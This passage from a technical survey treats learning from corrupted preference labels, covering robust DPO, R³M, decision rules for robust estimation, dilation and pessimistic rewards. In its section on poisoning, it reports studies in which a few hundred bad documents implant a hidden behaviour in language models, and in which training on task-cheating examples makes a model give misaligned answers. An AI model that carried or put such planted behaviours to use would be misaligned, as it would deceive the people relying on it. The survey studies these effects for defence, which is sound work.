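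Gao and colleagues also tried some simple protections. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't help, and sometimes hurt. A filter that dropped pairs of answers with similar rewards helped when the errors were concentrated on such pairs, even though it threw out more than half the data. It didn't help against uniformly random flips, because the remaining pairs had the same share of false labels. A very strict filter made results worse for every kind of error. The filter also used the same larger model that defined the correct labels, an advantage no developer has.

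Wu trained reward models on the HH-RLHF dataset after randomly swapping up to half the labels, and measured the average difference in reward between preferred and rejected answers. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved this difference for DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters, while Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion, required 32.6%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference should halve at about 15% for pairs that raters split 95 to 5, and at 25% for nearly even pairs. DeBERTa's result fits this prediction, but Gemma was more resistant than predicted.

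A developer could easily miss this damage. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the share of pairs that the reward model ranked correctly by only 0.9 percentage points. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that accuracy on a standard test of reward models fell only from 84.3% to 80.4% with 25% random label noise. Wu also had reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers. After training with half the labels swapped, a reward model's picks were no better than random, but the scores it gave them kept rising as it chose from more answers.

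More data seems to overcome random label errors in large networks, as the theory predicts. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that performance still followed its predicted trend when noise had changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, though the fit was slightly worse. The paper's explanation is that performance with noisy labels follows the trend closely only once there are enough labels for the errors to average out.

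### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapted DPO to labels that chance flips at a known rate η. They make the same correction as Zhou and colleagues, but apply it to the loss, which measures how badly the model fits each label. The corrected loss is

[(1 − η) × (loss for the label as given) − η × (loss for the opposite label)] / (1 − 2η)

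If η is zero, the method is ordinary DPO, so a developer who knows that nobody flipped any labels pays no premium.

If a developer guesses η, the share of flipped labels, wrongly, the fitted reward will be biased. Suppose 70% of honest raters prefer A, no labels are flipped, and the developer sets η to 10%. The correction treats the share preferring A as 75%, which raises the fitted reward difference from 0.85 to 1.10, and more labels won't remove this error. An older method, conservative DPO, adds the loss for the opposite label instead of subtracting it. This treats the share as 66% and lowers the difference to 0.66.

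Chowdhury and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons to train GPT-2 large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They tested both DPO and the older approach of fitting a reward model and then training a policy on it. A separate model scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Labels | Correction | Score with DPO | Score with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | None | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped | None | 0.88 | 0.78 |
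| 40% flipped | Conservative | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped | Robust | 0.99 | 0.94 |

According to the theory, 10,000 labels with 40% flipped carry about as much information as 400 correct ones. Robust DPO still matched the score for correct labels, probably because the task was too easy for the lost information to matter. The study did not test robust DPO on correct labels with η set above zero, which would have been the most useful test for measuring the premium.

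On unaltered HH-RLHF data, robust DPO improved the win rate of Llama-2-7B by 51.2% over the starting model, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues didn't know the true error rate, so they tried four values of η and kept the best, 10%.

### A separate error term for each comparison

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, proposed a method called R³M that doesn't need a flip rate. It gives every comparison its own error term, δ, which can explain a label that the rewards do not. If a rater chose A over B, the model becomes

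P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + δ))), where d = r(A) − r(B)

Training adds a penalty of λδ to the loss, where λ is between 0 and 1. The penalty makes the error terms sparse, meaning that most of them are zero. The method alternates between updating the rewards and setting each error term to its best value:

δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − d, 0)

With λ = 0.2, log(1/λ − 1) is 1.39. If the reward model already scores the chosen answer 2 points higher than the other, δ is zero and the label counts as usual. If it scores the chosen answer 3 points lower, δ is 4.39 and accounts for most of the disagreement. In an ordinary fit, that label's influence on the rewards would be 0.95 out of a possible 1. Under R³M, no label's influence can exceed λ, so the method is a version of Huber's cap for comparisons. Because the formula is so simple, R³M takes hardly any more computing time than ordinary training.

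The cap can distort what the model learns from honest raters. If 70% of them choose A over B and λ is 0.2, the fitted reward difference settles at about 2.4 instead of 0.85, and collecting more votes does not correct it. A λ of 0.7 or more would avoid this distortion but would also give each false label more influence.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error in the rewards is at most of order

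(number of false labels + number of rewards to estimate) / n

The result covers rewards that are listed separately or are weighted sums of features. With 10,000 labels, 100 rewards and 100 false labels, the bound is 0.02 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants. But the theorem sets the cap at the maximum strength of 1, where the cap has no effect. The theorem therefore applies equally to the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit and doesn't show that the error terms help.

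The evidence that they help comes from experiments. Bukharin and colleagues first trained three simulated robots with small networks, using three kinds of false label at three levels each. R³M did better than ordinary training in all but one of the 27 cases. In the exception, only 6.25% of labels were false, and R³M reached 90% of the performance of a robot trained on the true reward, compared with 94% for ordinary training. This gap could be a small loss from using R³M, but results varied by 7 or 8 points between runs. The comparison did not include a case where all labels were correct.

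They then trained Llama-2 7B on unaltered data, with Claude 3 Sonnet comparing its answers to the starting model's on 800 prompts per task.

| Method | Win rate in dialogue | Win rate in summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| DPO with R³M | 64.1% | 62.1% |
| DPO with a data filter | 55.1% | 62.6% |

Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance may explain part of these differences. R³M gave a positive error term to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summarisation labels, and Claude 3's judgments differed from those labels more often than from the rest. The filter trains a model, drops the pairs whose responses the model scores too similarly, and trains again. It did well on the summaries, but on the dialogues it did nearly 5 points worse than no protection. If the dialogue data really had few false labels, this loss is close to a direct measurement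 of how much the filter lowers performance when there is little to protect against.

When Bukharin and colleagues flipped additional labels at random, R³M continued to outperform DPO on both tasks, with a larger margin on summaries. They reported these results only in a graph.

### Results on newer models

Researchers have since proposed many other versions of DPO for unreliable labels. *PORT* (2026) sorts them into those that soften every label, those that filter out suspicious pairs, and those that give such pairs less weight. One version adapts Winsorising, a method statisticians used on outliers in the 1960s.

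*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compares several of these methods on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, without adding any errors to it. The paper's own method, also called PLC-DPO, estimates during training whether each label is correct, reversed or effectively a tie. The table shows how often each method's answers beat those of ordinary DPO, averaged over seven sets of test questions. A score below 50 means the protection made the model worse.

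| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Phi-2 2.7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO (softens all labels) | 46.3 | 46.4 | 45.5 |
| Dr.DPO (reweights pairs) | 50.8 | 51.1 | 47.4 |
| RE-PO (estimates whether each label is correct) | 53.4 | 51.3 | 44.0 |
| ROPO (adjusts the loss and filters) | 51.3 | 60.0 | 59.3 |
| PLC-DPO | 54.2 | 59.4 | 63.3 |

Conservative DPO scored about 4 points lower than ordinary DPO on all three models. RE-PO raised the smallest model's score but lowered the largest model's by 6 points. ROPO and PLC-DPO scored higher than ordinary DPO on average, so protection doesn't always lower performance on unaltered data.

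These gains don't show that the methods would preserve learning efficiency on honest labels. Wu notes that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, which went unnoticed for months, affected which answer counted as preferred in nearly half of the examples. The size of the gains also depends on the judge. For the largest model, PLC-DPO won 76.9% of the comparisons on one set of questions in the main test, but only 61.3% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge. Chowdhury, Bukharin and Cho, each with colleagues, tested methods they had invented.

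*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) varied the strength of protection within a single method and tested it with 0%, 30% and 60% of labels flipped. Weaker protection tended to do better when few labels were flipped, and stronger protection was steadier when many were. Choosing Huber's cap involves the same trade-off. But at 60% most labels are wrong, so a strongly protected model may do better there just because it learns less from them.

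### Does harm depend on the share or the number of bad examples?

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, average quality fell as the share of false labels rose. Bad data can also teach a model a hidden behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, and whether it does seems to depend more on the number of bad examples than on their share.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. About 250 bad documents were enough to produce a hidden behaviour in all of them, while 100 were not. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the bad documents made up 0.00016% of its training text. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the number of bad examples again mattered most, and increasing the clean data from 1,000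 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

These results are consistent with the example about recommending a doctor, where thousands of honest labels on other subjects did nothing to offset 50 false ones. If the clean data never include the rare situation, the bad examples are the model's only evidence about how to behave in it.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of bad data. They trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples meant to pass on a harmless trait, answering in German when a particular cue was present. With these examples alone, the model never answered in German. After they added 100,000 clean examples of the same task, it answered in German 72% of the time when the cue was present and never without it. In training sets of a fixed size, the effect was strongest when 30% of the examples were bad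 and disappeared when all of them were.

Their explanation is that the bad examples always combine the task with the cue, so the model can't tell which of the two the trait belongs to. Clean examples of the same task without the cue rule out the task. Clarke and colleagues capture this with a simple regression model, in which the model learns a fraction of the trait equal to

1 / (1 + c/b + c/(a + qg))

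Here b is the number of bad examples, g is the number of clean ones, and q, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how similar the clean examples are to the bad ones. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the cue. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 bad examples, the fraction is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean examples that match perfectly (q = 1). With only 100 bad examples, it can't exceed about 6%, however much clean data the developer adds.

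In the experiments, unrelated clean data generally had little or no such effect, and often weakened the trait. But the effect extended to more serious behaviour. After training on examples of cheating on tasks, each with an instruction that permitted it, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when it received that instruction. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the figure rose to 15.7%.

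A developer who checks each rater's data separately could therefore approve a batch that becomes harmful once combined with honest data. It is less clear how far this applies to preference labels. Souly and colleagues and Clarke and colleagues trained models to imitate text, not to learn from comparisons, and Clarke and colleagues used small models. They also cite earlier work on RLHF in which false labels had to make up at least about 5% of the preference data to produce a hidden behaviour that worked on every topic. The share of bad data may therefore matter more when models learn from comparisons, at least for behaviour that broad.

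### Which predictions hold for large networks

The theory's predictions about randomly flipped labels hold up fairly well. Damage accelerates as the flip rate approaches one half, correcting for the right flip rate recovers much of the lost performance, and stronger protection tends to reduce learning efficiency more when few labels are false. Clarke and colleagues' result is consistent with the theory, since a simple linear model reproduces it, but it contradicts the assumption that a fixed number of bad examples must matter less as a dataset grows.

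It is harder to predict which false labels do the most damage. In a linear model, a label has more influence when the two answers differ more, so reversing the clearest comparisons should do the most harm. Consistent with this, one of Bukharin and colleagues' simulated robots reached only 9% of the performance possible with the true reward, or 21% with R³M, when they reversed the clearest 25% of comparisons. But when Wu swapped the clearest 30% of labels in HH-RLHF, the reward models still learned most of what they had learned from the original labels, whereas they learned almost nothing when the closest 30% were swapped. One possible reason is that a language model already favours the right answer in clear cases because of its earlier training.

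The formulas are also poor guides to how many labels a language model needs. In the experiment with film reviews, Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on the lost reward is of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2η), where d is the number of features. GPT-2 large has 1,280 features, so with 10,000 labels and 40% flipped the bound is about 1.8, and the omitted constants make it larger. The reward cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, yet robust DPO scored 0.99.

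Most of the theory treats a model's features as fixed, but Liu and colleagues point out that developers usually train the whole reward model, so labels change the features as well as the weights on them. When Chowdhury and colleagues extend their bound to neural networks, it no longer shrinks to zero as labels accumulate, even if every label is correct.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the error floor or the effect of coverage. Most of them flip labels at random or by a simple rule, while the theory assumes an adversary who picks the most damaging labels. None of them varies how well the comparisons cover the possible answers, so they can't show whether the harm from a deliberate attack on a language model grows in proportion to ε, its square root or its fourth root.

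## How much efficiency it is rational to give up

Whether a developer should use a protected method depends on how much learning efficiency it gives up and how likely the harm from manipulation is, as with Anscombe's fire insurance.

### Three rules for choosing a method

Let R₀ be a method's average loss when all the data are honest, and R₁ its average loss under a particular attack. If the developer can put a probability p on the attack, the standard advice is to choose the method with the smallest expected loss:

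(1 − p)R₀ + pR₁

The minimax rule ignores p and chooses the method with the smallest worst-case loss:

max(R₀, R₁)

Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed a compromise. Let M be the smallest worst-case loss that any available method achieves, and c an extra amount that the developer is willing to risk. Their rule is to

minimise (1 − p)R₀ + pR₁ among methods with max(R₀, R₁) ≤ M + c

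Here p can be a rough guess from experience, because the cap limits the harm if the guess is wrong. Setting c to zero gives the minimax rule, and a very large c gives the expected-loss rule.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 scores, and honest scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In an attack, each score has a 5% chance of being false, and every false score lies 10 above the true mean. The attack shifts the mean by 0.5 but the median by only 0.066. The table gives the average squared error.

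| Method | All scores honest | Under attack | Expected loss if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0010 | 0.256 | 0.0035 |
| Huber's estimator, cap at 1.345 | 0.00105 | 0.0087 | 0.0011 |
| Median | 0.0016 | 0.0061 | 0.0016 |

The median is worth its premium once

p/(1 − p) > (extra loss on honest data) / (loss avoided under attack)

The median's extra loss without an attack is 0.00057, and the loss it avoids under attack is about 0.25, so it is better than the mean once the chance of attack exceeds about 0.23%, or one dataset in 440. Huber's estimator has a much smaller extra loss and is better than the mean once the chance exceeds 0.02%. The median is better than Huber's estimator only if the chance is above 17%.

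With p at 1%, the expected-loss rule therefore picks Huber's estimator. The minimax rule picks the median, even if the chance of attack is one in a million. Hodges and Lehmann's rule picks the median if c is 0.002, because only the median meets the cap. If c is 0.003, it picks Huber's estimator, which then also meets the cap and has lower expected loss.

The cap is most useful when the developer's guess about p is too low. If the guess is 0.01%, the mean has the smallest expected loss, about 3% below that of Huber's estimator. But if p is actually 5%, the mean's expected loss is nearly ten times that of Huber's estimator. With c at 0.003, the developer gives up that 3% and avoids the much larger loss.

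The break-even point also depends on the amount of data. As scores accumulate, the median's extra error in the absence of an attack shrinks, while the damage an attack does to the mean hardly changes. With 100 scores, the median is the better choice if the chance of attack is above 2%, and with 100,000 scores, if it is above 0.0023%. These figures are based on squared error, which gives large errors extra weight. If the developer cares about the average size of the error instead, the break-even point for 1,000 scores rises from 0.23% to about 1.5%.

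### When the scale is narrow

On most rating scales, false scores can't be 10 standard deviations from the true mean. Suppose raters move a slider from 1 to 5, and honest scores are roughly normal around 3 with a standard deviation of 1. The worst an attacker can do is enter 5s, which are only two standard deviations above the mean. If 5% of scores are false, the mean shifts by 0.1 and its squared error is 0.011. The median doesn't depend on how far above it the false scores are, so its error is still 0.0061.

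The median now avoids a loss of only 0.005, so the chance of attack has to exceed 10% before the median is worth the efficiency it gives up. Huber's estimator is worth using once that chance reaches about 2%. If the false scores could lie no more than 1.4 standard deviations above the centre, the mean would be more accurate than the median even under attack.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

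An attacker who stands to profit is more likely to attack an estimator that is easier to manipulate, but the expected-loss rule assumes that the chance of an attack is the same whichever estimator the developer uses. Suppose the scores are on the original scale, where false scores can lie 10 points above the mean. A seller gains $10,000 for each point by which the estimated score rises, and the false accounts cost $1,000. The attack brings in $5,000 against the mean, about $860 against Huber's estimator, and $660 against the median, so the seller attacks only if the developer uses the mean.

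No single value of p describes this situation, because the chance of attack is 100% with one method and zero with the others. The fair comparison is between the mean under attack, which has a squared error of 0.256, and Huber's estimator with honest data, which has a squared error of 0.00105. A developer who used the median for years without seeing an attack might conclude that it was unnecessary, switch to the mean, and be attacked immediately.

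If the aim is deterrence, the developer should use the method that loses the least efficiency while still making an attack unprofitable. Raising Huber's cap from 1.345 to 1.7 would reduce the efficiency loss from about 5% to 2%, and the seller's gain would be about $980, still less than the attack costs. But this leaves almost no margin, and the attack would become profitable if the seller could buy accounts for $900.

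The minimax rule makes sense when an attacker knows the method and wants to cause as much loss as possible. It is too cautious when the attacker wants something else, as the seller does, or can't find out which method the developer uses. The developer can't tell from the ratings alone how many are false, so they have to judge the threat from outside evidence, such as what false accounts cost. The attacker's knowledge also matters for bandit learners, because an attacker who knows the learner's tolerance C̄ can plan to exceed it.

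### Good's theorem

Worst-case rules can also lead a learner to refuse free information. A learner that maximises expected utility never needs to do this, according to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, set out the proof. Suppose someone must choose an action a whose value, U(a, h), depends on an unknown fact h. If they choose now, the best expected value is

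max over a of Σₕ P(h) U(a, h)

If they first learn a piece of evidence e, it is

Σₑ P(e) × [max over a of Σₕ P(h | e) U(a, h)]

Let a* be the best action without the evidence e. For every possible e, the best action given e is at least as good as a* given e. Averaged over every possible e, the informed choice is therefore worth at least as much as a* was before the evidence. It is worth more if some possible e would make a different action better.

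In Bradley and Steele's example, one urn holds ten black marbles and another holds ten white ones. A coin toss selects an urn, and someone offers a bet that pays 3 if a marble drawn from it is black and loses 1 if it is white. Taking the bet without knowing which urn was selected is worth 1 on average. A person who first learns which urn it is can decline the bet when it is the white one, which raises the average to 1.5.

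The theorem holds only if the information leaves the value of the outcomes unchanged, so it doesn't cover learning who the murderer is before reading a detective novel. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* points out that the theorem also assumes people are certain they will update by conditionalisation. This means replacing each probability with its value given the evidence. If there is a chance q that the person in the urn example will get confused and bet only when the urn is white, learning is worth 1.5 − 2q, so they should refuse to look if q exceeds 25%. A developer who suspects that false labels will mislead the training process faces a similar choice.

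Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, go further and argue that the theorem may be false. They hold that one should make one's action depend on the answer to a question, and that looking first is rational only when it makes the action depend on the answer.

### Dilation

Worst-case reasoning often starts from a set of probabilities, because the learner doesn't know which one is right. Suppose the two urns hold ten marbles each, ten black and ten white in all, but nobody knows how the colours are divided. Before the coin toss, the chance of drawing black is exactly 50%, since any excess of black in one urn means an equal shortage in the other. Once the person knows which urn the coin selected, the chance could be anything from 0% to 100%. This widening, called dilation, occurs here whichever urn the coin selects.

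A person who judges each option by its lowest expected value would accept the bet before learning which urn it is, because the bet is worth 1 under every division of the marbles. Afterwards, the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3, so they would refuse it and get 0. If they foresee this, they will pay any fee below 1 to avoid being told. Bradley and Steele cite similar examples from *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, a 2008 paper by Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld.

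*Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) investigates when dilation occurs. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) describes dilation as a uniform loss of precision that conflicts with Good's result.

Dilation can arise in Huber's contamination model too. Suppose honest raters split evenly between A and B, and up to 10% of votes may be false. The chance that the next vote is for A is then between 45% and 55%. Suppose the learner then finds out that the vote came in the morning, as half of honest votes do. All the false votes might come in the morning, where they would make up 18% of morning votes, so the range widens to between 41% and 59%. Learning that the vote came in the afternoon would widen the range just as much. A worst-case learner that would act on a 45% chance but not on a 41% chance would therefore accept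 some loss to avoid learning the time of day.

### The defenders' reply

Bradley and Steele defend using sets of probabilities but recommend a more permissive rule, which forbids an option only if another option has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. They compare the set to a committee whose members each hold one precise view. One member might be certain that the selected urn contains only black marbles if it is the first urn and only white marbles if it is the second.

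After dilation the committee disagrees about the bet, so the rule allows it to bet or refuse. For the member just described, learning could therefore have an expected value of −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on what the committee does with each urn. Paying 0.2 to stay ignorant is worth 0.8, which is within the range for learning, so neither choice is clearly better and the rule permits both.

They prove that this holds in general. For any member, the committee might later make the choices that member thinks best, and by Good's theorem those choices are worth at least as much as staying ignorant. Giving something up to avoid free information is therefore sometimes permitted but never required. They argue that this is enough, and that no plausible rule for sets of probabilities can do better.

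The reply is less satisfying for a value learner, because a program has to choose even in undecided cases. If its designer settles those cases by the worst case, the program will predict that it would refuse the bet, and will again pay to stay ignorant.

A designer can avoid the problem by choosing a complete plan before any evidence arrives. The plan "find out which urn it is, then bet anyway" is worth 1 however the marbles are divided, so its worst case is as good as that of staying ignorant. Minimax estimators are also chosen in advance, and more data can't worsen the best achievable worst case because the designer can always choose a method that ignores the new data. Refusing free information is a problem only for learners that recalculate the worst case after each piece of evidence.

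Bradley and Steele do not count such plans as options, because they treat a person's later choices as outside that person's present control. Odysseus treated his own later choices this way when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they passed the sirens. This is a reasonable view of people, but a developer can often bind a program to a plan. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, likewise argue that a learner with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information, since this avoids dilation.

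### A corrupted past or a bad future

A worst case can be false data the learner has already received or unfavourable conditions after it starts acting. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, show that these two threats call for opposite responses.

Robust statistics deals with data that someone may have corrupted before the developer sees them. Because the damage is already done, the developer can try to repair it, and chooses the estimate θ together with a repaired version Q of the data:

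minimise over θ, and minimise over Q near the data, the average loss of θ under Q

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) assumes that the data are sound but that conditions may change after the developer has committed to θ:

minimise over θ the largest average loss under any Q near the data

The median fits the first formula. We give each of n scores a positive weight, with the reciprocals of the weights adding up to n², and choose the weights and the centre together to minimise the weighted sum of squared distances from the centre. For a given centre, the best weights are inversely proportional to the scores' distances from it, and the sum becomes the square of the average distance. The best centre is therefore the one with the smallest average distance, which is the median. Distant scores get little weight, whereas in DRO the adversary gives extra weight to whatever hurts the learner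 most.

The difference can change what a value learner does. Suppose 100 users report how much a frank answer helped them. Ninety-five report a benefit of 1 and five report a loss of 10, for an average of 0.45. A blander answer is worth 0.3 to everyone. A robust statistician who suspects the five extreme reports drops them, values the frank answer at 1 and chooses it. A developer who uses DRO might allow for twice as many harmed users in future. That would lower the frank answer's average to −0.1, so the developer would choose the bland one.

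If the five reports are false, the attack has succeeded only against the developer who used DRO, since even the plain average favours the frank answer. If they are true and the share of such users doubles, the developer who used robust statistics has picked an answer that does harm on average. If they are true and nothing changes, DRO gives up 0.15 per user.

Some of that loss of efficiency may disappear with more data. A developer who worries only that the sample is too small can consider a narrower range of distributions as reports accumulate. But collecting more old reports doesn't shrink a real change in who uses the system, so protecting against such a change permanently reduces efficiency.

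### Pessimistic rewards

RLHF developers use a form of DRO to stop policies from exploiting errors in the reward model. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a general formula for it. They replace the single reward for each answer with a probability distribution over possible rewards. An imaginary adversary may then change this distribution to lower the average reward, but pays a penalty of τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

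pessimistic reward = −τ log(average of e^(−r/τ))

If the distribution is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the adversary's best move is to shift it downwards. A shift of s lowers the reward by s and adds a penalty of τs²/(2σ²). The total is smallest when s = σ²/τ, which gives

pessimistic reward = μ − σ²/(2τ)

Hahami and colleagues set τ equal to the weight on staying near the starting model, but note that the two weights can differ.

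Suppose a familiar answer has an estimated mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while an unfamiliar one has an estimated mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 1. With τ = 1, the pessimistic rewards are 0.995 and 0.8. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, pessimism lowers how often the trained policy gives the unfamiliar answer from 57% to 45%. If the estimated means are correct, the policy's average reward falls from 1.17 to 1.14, slightly below the starting model's 1.15.

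The variance term has a minus sign because the formula assumes an adversary. Uncertainty alone does not justify this penalty. Someone who maximised expected reward would use μ and ignore the variance. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version of the formula in which the variance term has a plus sign, so that uncertainty counts in an answer's favour.

The formula includes, as special cases, several existing ways to combine the scores of a group of reward models. A very large τ gives the average score, and a τ close to zero gives the lowest. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average is exact for normal distributions but can be very inaccurate for others. If eight models score an answer at 1 and two score it at −1, then with τ = 0.1 the exact formula gives −0.84, while the variance formula gives −2.96, far below any model's score. The variance is also hard to estimate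 from a few models, with a typical error of about 71% for five.

More seriously, the variance penalty doesn't correct a biased mean. Suppose honest raters prefer a flattering answer to a plain one 40% of the time, so the true reward difference is −0.41. An adversary who controls 20% of the votes and always picks flattery raises this share to 52%, and the fitted difference becomes 0.08. The table shows the pessimistic estimate of that difference with τ = 0.1, using a variance that reflects only random error in the votes.

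| Votes | Fitted difference | Variance penalty | Pessimistic difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.078 |

With 100 votes the learner still prefers the plain answer, but only because it is uncertain, and with 10,000 votes in the same proportions it becomes confident and prefers flattery. Training several reward models doesn't help if they all learn from the same false votes, because they will agree on the wrong answer. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the pessimistic reward is only as informative as the distribution behind it, and cite earlier work showing that groups of reward models can share failures.

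Protecting against false votes requires a penalty that remains as votes accumulate, like the part of Zhang and colleagues' penalty that accounts for contamination.
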